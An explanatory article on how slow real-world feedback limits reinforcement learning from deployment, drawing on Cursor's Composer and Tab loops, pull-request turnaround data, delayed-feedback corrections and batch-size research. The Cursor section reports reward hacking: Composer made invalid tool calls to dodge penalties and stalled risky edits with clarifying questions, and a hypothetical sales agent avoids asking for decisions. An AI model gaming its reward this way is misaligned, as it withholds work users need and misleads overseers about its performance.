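# How slow real-world feedback limits AI systems that learn from experience

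## Learning from outcomes that arrive late

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for improving an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score for the result, and a training program adjusts it so that actions with good scores become more likely. The score arrives in seconds or minutes for a game or a programming exercise, but takes days or months for much real work, and this delay affects how fast the system can improve.

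Suppose a small software company uses one AI agent, a language model that can run programs and send messages, for three jobs. On Monday morning the agent tries to fix a bug, and the company's automated tests pass or fail ten minutes later. That afternoon it submits a change to an open-source project, whose maintainer merges or rejects it on Friday. It also emails a possible customer, who will sign a contract in six months or drop out before then.

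### Policies, episodes and rounds

The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its instructions determine its *policy*, its current way of choosing actions. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the final outcome. In the sale, an episode runs from the opening email to the signature. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a signed contract and 0 for a lost sale.

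*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language agents for long tasks, uses the standard formal version. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The environment then moves to a new state. Training looks for the weights that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

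$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

When only the final outcome counts, every reward before the last is zero and the sum reduces to $r_T$. The index $t$ counts actions, so the formula leaves out calendar time. The bug fix and the sale are therefore formally the same kind of problem, even though $r_T$ arrives after ten minutes for the bug fix and after half a year for the sale.

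An *update* changes the model in response to rewards. A *round* is the full cycle of acting, receiving outcomes, updating the model and releasing the improved version, which then does the next batch of work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs such rounds on its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, computes new weights, tests for regressions and releases the result. Each round takes about five hours.

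This is *deployment learning*, which means improving a model from the results of real work it does for users or in the physical world. The usual alternative is *simulated RL*, reinforcement learning in software environments that a developer can reset, copy and score automatically. The bug fix is a borderline case, because the company could copy its code and tests into a sandbox and have the agent practise the same repair a thousand times, but it couldn't copy the customer. Jackson and colleagues similarly report that, for their own product, simulating the user's computer is far easier than simulating the user.

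Data is *on-policy* when it comes from the policy being trained, and *off-policy* when it comes from an older or different one. When a model learns from deployment, collecting fresh on-policy data takes time. Cursor explained that it has to release each new version of Tab, its autocomplete model, to users and watch what happens before it can take the next training step. Jackson and colleagues say that speed keeps their data on-policy or nearly so. They expect older data to make training harder and to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

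*Credit assignment* means deciding which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome. The sale might involve forty emails, two demonstrations and a revised quote, but the only feedback the agent gets is that the customer signed. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), another paper on language agents, treats turning one final result into reliable credit for each step as a central difficulty that is worst for decisions made far from the end.

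### What a late outcome does to learning

*Feedback latency* is the calendar time between an action and the arrival of the outcome used to judge it. The table gives illustrative numbers for the three jobs, based only on this wait and not on the time for training and release.

| Job | Wait for the outcome | Successive rounds per year, at most | Updates during the wait, if the company updates daily |
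|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 10 minutes | about 52,600 | 0 |
| Submitted change | 4 days | 91 | 4 |
| Sale | 6 months | 2 | about 180 |

The most obvious effect of late outcomes is that the system gets fewer rounds of learning. The wait hardly matters for the bug fix, where a five-hour round like Cursor's allows about 1,750 rounds a year and the time is spent collecting data, training and testing. For the sale, the wait takes up nearly all of each round. The table counts successive rounds, and running more copies of the agent at once does not add any. A thousand copies could open a thousand sales in January and bring back a thousand results in July, but until July no copy would have acted on a lesson from any of them.

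During the six-month wait, the company can update the model every day on results from the quicker jobs. But then the sales data is old when it arrives. *Staleness* is the number of updates made between the policy that produced an episode and the policy now being trained on it. For the opening email, it would be about 180. Several policies produced the episode, because a different version of the model wrote each month's messages. The world changes too. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey centred on systems that interact with people, that digital health technology and society change enough within a few years to alter how actions relate to rewards. Meanwhile, the company accumulates *pending outcomes*, which are sales that don't yet count as successes or failures.

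A long wait also gives other causes time to affect the outcome. Very little besides the agent's patch can change a test result within ten minutes, but over a six-month sale the customer's budget may shrink, or a human colleague may step in and save the deal. Much of this is noise, which averages out over enough sales. A *confounder* is harder to deal with because it affects the outcome and is also related to the agent's action. Suppose the agent starts offering discounts in March, the same month a rival raises its prices, and more sales close in September. Either change could explain the increase, and data on more sales from the same months won't separate their effects.

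These problems need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse. Daily updates keep the model improving on quick jobs, but the sales data goes stale. Waiting for every sale to close before updating the model would keep the data on-policy but eliminate nearly all the rounds of training. Neither approach addresses the problem of the rival's prices.

### Other kinds of slowness

Feedback latency is different from a model's response time, though the two are easily confused. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported a 2026 comparison of coding agents in which mean time per task ranged from 6.7 minutes for Composer 2.5 in Cursor's own tool to 17.7 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. Saving eleven minutes helps a user who is waiting at the screen, but if the maintainer takes three days to review the change, it shortens the time from start to verdict by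 only about 0.25%.

Compute cost is also separate. In the same comparison, the mean cost of a task was $0.44 for one system and $4.14 for another. A developer with a fixed budget can buy more than nine times as many attempts from the cheaper system. The extra attempts may be very valuable, but spending more on processors does not reduce the time the maintainer needs for reading.

People most often confuse latency with the number of steps in a task, partly because researchers call many-step tasks "long-horizon". Gazi and colleagues define the *horizon* as the number of decision times in an episode, and note that decisions may come every millisecond or twice a day. A simulated game can have thousands of moves and finish in seconds, so it has a severe credit assignment problem within the episode but almost no latency problem. A clinical trial that assigns each patient to a treatment once has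 a horizon of one and almost no credit assignment problem within the episode, but its latency problem is severe because the health outcome may take six months to appear.

Latency also varies inside a single episode. The opening email waits six months for its verdict and the last phone call waits a day.

Longer tasks tend to bring longer waits for feedback. Jackson and colleagues write that most Composer sessions are short enough for user feedback to arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then become rarer but clearer, since the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit. The delay alone does not determine how much information each episode provides for learning.

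### Silver and Sutton's proposal

The best-known case for training on slow real-world results, even though fast simulations exist, is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). It was written by David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation of human text is running into a limit because developers have used up most of the high-quality data, or soon will, and because the data cannot contain discoveries that no human has made. They expect agents to learn mainly from *experience*, meaning data that an agent generates by acting in its environment, which can keep improving as the agent does.

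They want agents that learn from long streams of experience, carry information forward for years, and pursue goals on the same scale. Today's language models, they write, mostly handle short exchanges, with little carried over from one to the next and no aim beyond the current answer. Their examples include a health agent that follows a person's sleep and activity over many months, a language tutor that adapts its teaching over months or even years, and a science agent that tries to discover a new material. A single step towards such a goal may bring no immediate benefit, or may do harm in the short term, and still contribute to success later.

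Silver and Sutton would also change the rewards. They object to human *prejudgement*, where an expert rates an agent's answer before anyone has tried it, because an agent trained this way cannot find strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for the tutor, resting heart rate for the health agent, or a diner's report on whether a cake tasted good instead of an expert's opinion of the recipe. In the scheme they sketch, people still guide the agent through a neural network that combines grounded signals into one reward according to the user's stated goal and gradually adjusts the combination based on the user's satisfaction.

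Moving from prejudgement to grounded reward, as they propose, often means giving up a fast signal for a slower one that is closer to the truth. An expert can rate an exercise plan in a minute, while a resting heart rate may take weeks to change. The delays vary enormously across the signals they list. Error rates and "likes" can arrive almost at once, while profits and exam results take months. Atmospheric carbon dioxide, which they suggest as a reward for an agent working on global warming, responds over years to the actions of billions of people, so it is hard to see how one agent could identify its own contribution.

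Silver and Sutton know that long streams need better methods, and they call for new work on value functions (learned estimates of future reward) that can cope with sequences still in progress, and on world models, which an agent uses to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. They also count any adaptation as learning, whether it changes the weights or only what the agent has in its context, so an agent could adjust in the middle of a sale without waiting for an update. But this part of the essay proposes research rather than reporting results. The essay's main success story is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A proof checker is software that anyone can copy and rerun at will, so AlphaProof is evidence for simulated RL. It shows how far trial and error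 can go when feedback is quick and easy to get, but it provides little evidence about how well a tutor could learn from exam results that take a year to arrive.

The essay discusses the wait for outcomes near the end, as a possible safety benefit. Trials of a new drug take time no matter how good the AI that designed it is, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. They do not estimate how much the delays would slow it.

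Both men have since started companies. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that Silver's firm raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a $5 billion valuation, to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time.

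Sutton has, if anything, become more opposed to simulation. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called any simulation of the world "microscopic" compared with the real world. Khurram Javed, who co-founded the new lab, was less critical and saw value in simulators that an agent builds and corrects from its own experience. Javed also named Cursor's models as existing examples of continual learning, but had a reservation about *pooled experience*, the practice of combining outcomes from many copies of a model to train one shared update. Javed's concern was that a user who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with everyone else in the batch.

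### Delay in human and organisational learning

People who study organisations worried about slow feedback long before language models existed. John Sterman of MIT works in system dynamics, the modelling of feedback loops, accumulations and delays in social and industrial systems. In a 1994 paper on learning in complex systems, he described learning as a loop: people decide, observe the result, revise their beliefs and decide again. Delays reduce the number of times people can repeat this cycle, so they gain experience slowly and take longer to test their hypotheses. In complex systems, Sterman added, people also learn less from each cycle because so much else changes at the same time. He was describing human managers, but both problems also arise with the six-month sale.

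In Hazhir Rahmandad's computer simulations in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (2008), the complexity of what an organisation has to learn grew exponentially with the length of the delay. This can happen because today's results could reflect any combination of the choices made during the delay. If a firm picks one of three options each month and sees the effect two months later, there are $3^2 = 9$ possible combinations. With a ten-month delay, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

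Rahmandad found a second mechanism, which relates to Silver and Sutton's remark about steps that hurt before they help. The benefits of a long-term strategy take time to show, so the simulated organisations undervalued its early steps and dropped it too soon. Many settled into mediocre routines. An AI agent that learns from quick results could make the same mistake, for instance by pressing every customer to sign early.

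Sterman's point about the number of cycles applies to any learner that must see a result before it can improve on it. Rahmandad's results come from simulated firms, each learning from a single history. A developer of AI agents has parallel copies, exact records, earlier signals and simulated practice, which those firms lacked, but how far these can make up for the wait is in dispute. Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on the answer. If these resources make up for most of the wait, learning from deployment could compound quickly even where outcomes take months, but otherwise the slowest results will limit how fast agents improve.

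## Timing one full learning cycle

To time a full learning cycle, a developer needs six durations: the agent's work, the wait for a first outcome, the extra wait until that outcome counts as final, training, evaluation, and release. The extra wait is needed because outcomes can reverse. For example, a maintainer may merge the agent's change and *revert* it (take it out again) two weeks later because it broke something.

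The table uses assumed numbers for the software company's submitted change. The last column shows how much halving each part on its own would shorten the round.

| Part of the round | Assumed duration | Reduction from halving it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's work | 12 minutes | 0.02% |
| Wait for the merge | 4 days | 11% |
| Extra wait until the merge counts as final | 14 days | 39% |
| Training | 2 hours | 0.2% |
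| Evaluation | 1 hour | 0.1% |
| Release | 1 hour | 0.1% |

The round takes about 18 days, most of which is the extra wait. Treating the merge as final straight away would cut the round to about four days, but the company would then reward some changes that someone later reverts.

To build this table from real data, a developer can record a timestamp at each boundary in every episode and average the durations. Averages work better than medians because the medians of the parts don't generally add up to the median of the whole.

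The sum is right only if the parts happen one after another, and they often overlap. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer 2, described the simple approach to simulated RL as stopping training while the agent runs its practice sessions, then stopping the agent while the model trains. That leaves about half the hardware idle. If both run at once, the slower one sets the interval between updates. But each session still has to finish before the model can learn from it, and the weights may have changed by then. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to limit this staleness by loading new weights into the agent in the middle of a session.

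The interval between releases can be much shorter than a full learning cycle, as when a company updates its model daily but its sales take six months. Judging a claim about learning speed therefore requires knowing how old the outcomes behind each update are.

### How long a pull request waits

Coding agents usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone then merges or closes. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents made on the code-hosting site GitHub. They measured turnaround, the time from opening to merging or closing, in popular projects. The last column below shows requests that were neither merged nor rejected, apparently because they were still open when data collection ended in June 2025.

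| Author | Merged | Median wait | Rejected | Median wait | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 3.9 h | 16.1% | 27.6 h | 7.1% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 0.3 h | 21.3% | 2.4 h | 13.4% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 2.2 h | 48.4% | 93.9 h | 2.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 17.2 h | 32.1% | 4.6 h | 29.7% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 2.4 h | 21.5% | 1.1 h | 27.1% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.9 h | 32.7% | 1.8 h | 14.8% |

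Copilot's median working time was 12.8 minutes, or roughly 1% of the median wait for its merged requests.

Some of these waits are so short that the feedback may contain very little judgement about the code. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, analysed a later release of AIDev and found that 57.7% of the agent pull requests that were merged were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them, so the person merging the change may be the one who asked for it.

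The wait also depends heavily on which repository receives the change. About two-fifths of the variation in agents' turnaround (on a logarithmic scale) came from differences between repositories, even after Russo accounted for the agent, the change and the repository's visible characteristics. For waits of several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average had a typical wait about 2.8 times as long. A published median is therefore a poor guide to the wait at any particular repository.

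Comparisons with human developers also need care. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones in every quarter it examined, and that agents' merge times stayed largely stable. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the AIDev dataset have reached opposite conclusions about change size, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents, repositories and thresholds they include.

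The best figures for the slow tail come from vLLM and SGLang, two large open-source projects that make software for running language models. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers all their merged pull requests from human accounts, though the developers use AI tools heavily. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median wait was 1.04 days at vLLM and 0.62 days at SGLang. The slowest tenth took at least 16.8 days at vLLM and 14.3 days at SGLang.

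A round usually covers a batch of episodes, so its length depends on how long the developer waits for late results. At vLLM's pace, waiting for half of the eventual merges would take about a day, which allows at most about 350 successive rounds a year. Waiting for 90% would take 17 days and lower that maximum to 22. The study suggests that routine changes merge quickly while significant architectural ones need long discussion. If that's right, a model trained on the early half would learn mostly from routine changes.

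Reviewers can also fall behind. At vLLM, the ratio of merged to newly opened pull requests fell from 0.685 to 0.541, which suggests that changes were coming in faster than reviewers could handle them. A developer who responds to slow feedback by having agents submit more changes could make the wait longer.

### Reverts and sales

These turnaround figures all stop at merge or closure, before anyone knows whether the code works in use. Some tools now monitor the next stage. In September 2026, Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* announced a Cursor bot that follows a change from pull request into production and flags regressions. A training system could use these warnings to learn that a change it had counted as a success later caused a regression.

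A team can set the extra wait from its own history. It could look at changes that were merged more than a year ago and later reverted, and find the age by which 95% of them had been reverted. If that age is 14 days, a merge that hasn't been reverted by then is reasonably safe to count. Waiting for the last 5% would lengthen every round to catch a few more bad changes.

The same method works for sales, where a customer may cancel soon after signing. The six months in the running example is an assumption, and a company should replace it with the distribution of sales-cycle lengths in its own records, including lost and open deals. Timing only closed deals makes a new product's sales cycle look too short, because the slow deals are still open. For consumer purchases, *Display advertising* (2017) reports that the delay between clicking an advertisement and buying ranges from a few milliseconds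 to months.

### Correcting for pending outcomes

Suppose a share $p$ of episodes will eventually succeed, and a share $F(t)$ of those successes has arrived by age $t$. The success rate that a developer observes at that age is

$$p_{\text{obs}}(t) = p\,F(t)$$

Suppose maintainers will eventually merge 40% of a new model's changes, and 70% of those merges happen within three days. On day three, the company sees a merge rate of $0.40 \times 0.70 = 28\%$. If the old model's final merge rate is 35%, the new model looks seven percentage points worse, though it is five points better. A rule that automatically withdraws any model with a falling merge rate would therefore withdraw the better model.

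The simplest repair is to compare both models at the same age. On day three of its own changes, the old model would have shown $0.35 \times 0.70 = 24.5\%$, so the new one is ahead. The other repair is to divide by $F(t)$, which gives $0.28 / 0.70 = 40\%$. When a batch contains changes of different ages $t_i$, the estimate becomes the number of successes so far, $S$, divided by the sum of the shares that should have arrived:

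$$\hat{p} = \frac{S}{\sum_i F(t_i)}$$

Dividing removes the bias but increases the noise. With 100 changes on day three, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 6.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for complete data. If only 10% of the eventual merges had arrived, the standard error would be about 20 points, which is too large to rank the two models.

Both repairs assume that the new model's successes arrive on the same schedule as the old one's, which can easily be wrong. If the new model attempts harder changes and only half of its merges arrive by day three, the company observes 20%, divides by the old model's 70%, and gets 29% instead of the true 40%. The schedule is worth checking again whenever the agent's work changes.

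Leaving out pending cases and dividing successes by resolved cases gives the right answer only if successes and failures arrive at the same rate. In the example, suppose only 35% of the eventual rejections have arrived by day three. The company would then have merges for 28% of its changes and rejections for 21%, and would calculate a success rate of 57%.

In AIDev, an early count of resolved requests would overstate Devin's success rate, because its rejections took far longer than its merges, and understate Copilot's, because its rejections came sooner than its merges. Even at the end of data collection, leaving out unresolved requests raises Copilot's success rate from 38.2% to about 54%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) includes only closed requests, of which maintainers merged 6,774 out of 11,048 (61%). That suits a study of reviewers' decisions, but 61% is not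 the chance that a newly submitted change will succeed.

Russo faced this problem when comparing agents with humans. The records of human requests ran eleven months longer than those of agent requests. Applying the same cut-off date to both returned 8.1% of the resolved human requests to pending. It also raised the study's main result, the ratio of the agents' between-repository variance to the humans', from 1.39 to 1.76.

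The standard correction comes from online advertising, where nobody sends a notice that a customer has decided not to buy. Olivier Chapelle's 2014 paper *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* combines two models, one for whether a click will ever lead to a purchase and one for how long the purchase will take. If $x$ describes the case, $p(x)$ is its chance of eventual success and $\lambda(x)$ is the rate at which successes arrive, then the probability of having seen nothing by age $t$ is

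$$P(\text{no success yet}) = \underbrace{1 - p(x)}_{\text{never succeeds}} + \underbrace{p(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)t}}_{\text{succeeds later}}$$

Chapelle's method fits both models together by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed purchases, delays and silences most probable. This treats a silent case as partly undecided. In the merge example, if the company knew only that a change had not merged by day three, the chance of a later merge would be $0.12 / 0.72$, or one in six. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that after fitting, the developer keeps the first model and discards the delay model.

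The exponential term fits code review delays poorly. With vLLM's median of 1.04 days, an exponential delay would put the 90th percentile at about 3.5 days, but the measured figure is 16.8 days. For SGLang, it would be about 2.1 days, against a measured 14.3. An exponential model fitted to the typical request would therefore treat slow requests as failed much too early. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead estimates the shape of the delay from the data, and it predicted purchases better than the exponential version on a real dataset. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, weight training examples differently to make up for the missing purchases.

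### Cursor's production loop

Cursor has published more than most companies about a working system that learns from deployment. (The product has been called Grok Build since November 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Its first such loop trained Tab, the autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $q$, showing a suggestion earns $0.75q - 0.25(1-q)$ on average. This is positive only when $q$ is above 25%, so the model learns not to show suggestions with a lower chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

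Users accept or reject a Tab suggestion almost immediately, but releasing a version of the model and collecting enough data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Faster responses from users would hardly have shortened that time.

Composer, the coding agent, has a slower loop, in which each round uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues explain that software in the editor records how users respond, and that each new version must pass Cursor's evaluations, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. Users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so waiting for any one user takes up at most about a fifth of the round. The post gives no breakdown of the other four hours.

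Cursor's reason for moving this fast comes from the mathematics of its training method, the *policy gradient*. The method estimates how a small change in the weights $\theta$ would alter the expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and the average is over actions the current policy would take. After an update, the stored actions come from the previous policy, so the plain average is no longer an unbiased estimate. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal from users is noisy even with fresh data, so each step needs a large batch.

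The post reports an A/B test for Composer 1.5, in which some users got the new version and others the old one. The share of the agent's edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements on measures that users care about. But the post gives no baseline rates, margins of error or number of rounds, so an outsider can't work out the gain per round, which a forecast of compounding improvement would need. It also doesn't specify how long an edit had to survive to count as persisting.

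The loop also rewarded behaviour that Cursor didn't want. Composer sometimes made invalid *tool calls*, which are requests to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first left those examples out of training. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Developers who leave pending outcomes out of their data could create a similar incentive. An AI sales agent that gets no penalty for an open deal might learn never to ask a doubtful customer for a decision.

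The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward stopped the trend, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. The short round helped, because a company that released twice a year might not have been able to correct the behaviour for months.

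In an interview with Sequoia Capital recorded a few weeks after Composer 2 launched in 2026, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for the model, said that new versions still went out every few hours but that the process was "pretty inefficient". Each update had to be very large, and processors sat idle for long periods because Cursor insisted on fresh data. A step in simulated training takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 steps fit into one five-hour production round. In simulation, the model can also try the same task 16 or 128 times, while a real user's request produces one attempt. The model also has to be good before it can start learning from users, since people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

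Dzhulgakov called the production loop "the cherry on top" of the simulated training. Cursor's later announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, fits that description. It attributes the model's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex environments and new learning methods, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and gives no figures for learning from users.

Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the round while it worked out stable training settings, and would later have to lengthen it as the agent took on longer tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose each round takes four hours plus the wait for the user, and Cursor keeps its data on-policy by waiting for feedback on each version before training the next. With a one-hour wait, it could complete at most about 1,750 rounds a year. If users come back after eight hours, waiting takes up two-thirds of each round and the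 maximum falls to 730. With a three-day wait for a merge, it falls to about 115, and even instant training, evaluation and release would raise that only to about 122.

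## How far many parallel copies make up for waiting

A company that waits three days for each outcome can complete only about 115 rounds a year, but it can run as many copies of its agent in each round as it can afford. Running more copies gives each update more evidence. If the updates improve enough that the agent needs fewer of them, running copies in parallel can replace some of the waiting.

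### Steps against examples

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured how far this exchange can go. A *batch* is the set of examples that a training program averages over before it changes the weights. Let $S$ be the number of updates a model needs to reach some level of performance, and $E$ the total number of examples it uses on the way. $S_{\min}$ is the smallest number of updates that would do with unlimited examples, and $E_{\min}$ is the smallest number of examples that would do with unlimited updates. Across a range of tasks, training runs roughly followed

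$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Suppose an agent needs at least 500 updates and at least 1 million episodes.

| Episodes per update | Updates | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 222 | 5,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 million |
| 20,000 | 550 | 11 million |
| 200,000 | 505 | 101 million |

Moving from the first row to the second saves 4,000 updates and requires fewer than a million extra episodes, while moving from the third to the fourth saves 45 updates and requires 90 million more episodes. Adding copies can't reduce the number of updates below 500. The curve bends at the *critical batch size*, $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, which is 2,000 here.

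The floor exists because each update relies on a local measurement. The training program estimates the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would help most. Averaging over $B$ independent episodes divides the variance of that estimate by $B$, and the expected improvement from the best-sized step is

$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where $B_{\text{noise}}$, the *noise scale*, is roughly the variance of single-episode gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When $B$ is small, doubling it nearly doubles the improvement. When $B$ is large, the estimate is already accurate and the improvement stays near $\Delta L_{\max}$. Even a perfect gradient describes only the neighbourhood of the current weights, so after a step of a certain length the program has to measure again.

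The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image-compression network to more than 10 million observations for a team playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted it only to within an order of magnitude. Both typically grew at least tenfold during training, so extra copies become more useful as a model improves.

McCandlish and his co-authors also expected the noise scale to be larger when rewards are sparse and horizons are long. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested this on two simulated control tasks that gave one reward at the end. When they lengthened the episode from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for a swinging pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. So a long sale with one reward at the end can probably use more copies than a short bug fix. But those copies cancel out the extra noise and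 don't lower $S_{\min}$.

A company with few attempts per update can also train a *critic*, a second model that predicts the final reward from partway through the episode. In tests on command-line tasks, Wei and colleagues found that a critic-based method with 128 attempts per update matched a critic-free one with 512, but the advantage disappeared at 2,048 attempts.

### Useful batch sizes for language models

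In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with different batch sizes. They recorded what each run needed to reach about 77% on problems from two years of a competition for American school students.

| Answers per update | Updates | Total answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
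| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size to 8,192 answers cut the number of updates eightfold without increasing the total number of answers needed. A still larger batch cut the updates from 15 to 6 but needed 60% more answers. With fixed hardware and instant scoring, training finished soonest with batches of 8,192. A developer with slow feedback might prefer the larger batch, because if every update had to wait four days for its outcomes, going from 15 updates to 6 would save 36 days.

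The experiment doesn't show how low the number of updates can go, since the last doubling of the batch still halved it. The counts are approximate because the researchers tested the model only at intervals. The largest batch also used 4,096 of the 4,853 available problems at a time, so a larger batch could have added few new ones.

More copies don't help much unless the developer also retunes the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step. Li, Wang and colleagues raised it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers, the model needed 100 updates with the old rate and 60 with the retuned one.

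Six updates is also very few compared with large training runs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps. If each step needed a five-hour production round like Cursor's, the run would take more than four years. They found that models trained with larger batches improve more slowly per unit of compute at first but reach higher final performance, so a short trial can make a large batch look worse than it is.

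A developer who waits months for a batch will want to get several updates out of it. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Clocks* by splitting each batch into eight parts and taking one step on each. At the middle of their three learning rates, increasing the batch from 512 to 4,096 answers raised the total number of answers needed to reach 15% accuracy by 72%. The eightfold batch cut the number of rounds by a factor of about 4.7 rather than eight. At the highest learning rate, the factor was only 3.4. They attribute the shortfall to the larger batch's longer steps, which move the model past the point where the measured direction still helps.

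Reusing a batch this way can also make training collapse. Reinforcement learning programs commonly use a *clip*, which stops an update from pushing a word's probability further once it has moved a set distance. Without the clip, training in *Two Clocks* collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 answers at either batch size, which took 81 rounds with the small batch but only 7 to 10 with the large one. With the clip, the large batch didn't collapse within the training budget at its normal learning rates.

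Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts between parallel attempts at the same problem and successive updates, and concluded that the two are "not interchangeable". On easier problems, the best number of parallel attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off at around 512, with no further gain from going as high as 2,048. More parallel attempts helped partly by reducing interference, where an update that improves performance on one problem damages it on another.

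On harder problems, the best number of attempts levelled off sooner. If the model can't yet solve a problem, a thousand attempts may all fail in the same way and give no signal about what to change. Updating more often on problems the model sometimes solved worked better.

### Many updates from a few deployments

The trade-off between steps and examples is measured in updates, but a company with slow feedback waits once per round of feedback, and it can make many updates in each round. If its training program can make 100 useful updates from each batch, 500 updates need only five rounds.

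*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta et al., 2020) introduced *deployment efficiency*, a measure based on how many times a learner changes the policy that collects its data. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, updates its policy after every action, so it makes half a million to a million deployments on common simulated-robot benchmarks. The paper's method, BREMEN, learned the same kinds of task in 5 to 10 deployments.

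In each deployment, BREMEN collects 100,000 or 200,000 *transitions*, each consisting of an action and the change that followed. It trains several neural networks on all the data so far to predict the robot's next state. It then trains a policy to imitate the one that collected the latest data, and improves this policy on episodes simulated by the networks. It updates the policy in small steps to stay close to behaviour that the data covers, because the networks' predictions are unreliable elsewhere. BREMEN acts in the environment again only after this training.

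In their main comparison, Matsushima and colleagues gave every method the same number of deployments and amount of data per deployment, on four tasks with five random starts each. Under those limits, SAC and the other methods often barely improved, even after a search for better settings. When SAC could update freely, it needed substantially less data than BREMEN. So BREMEN reduced the number of deployments but used more data, much as a larger batch does.

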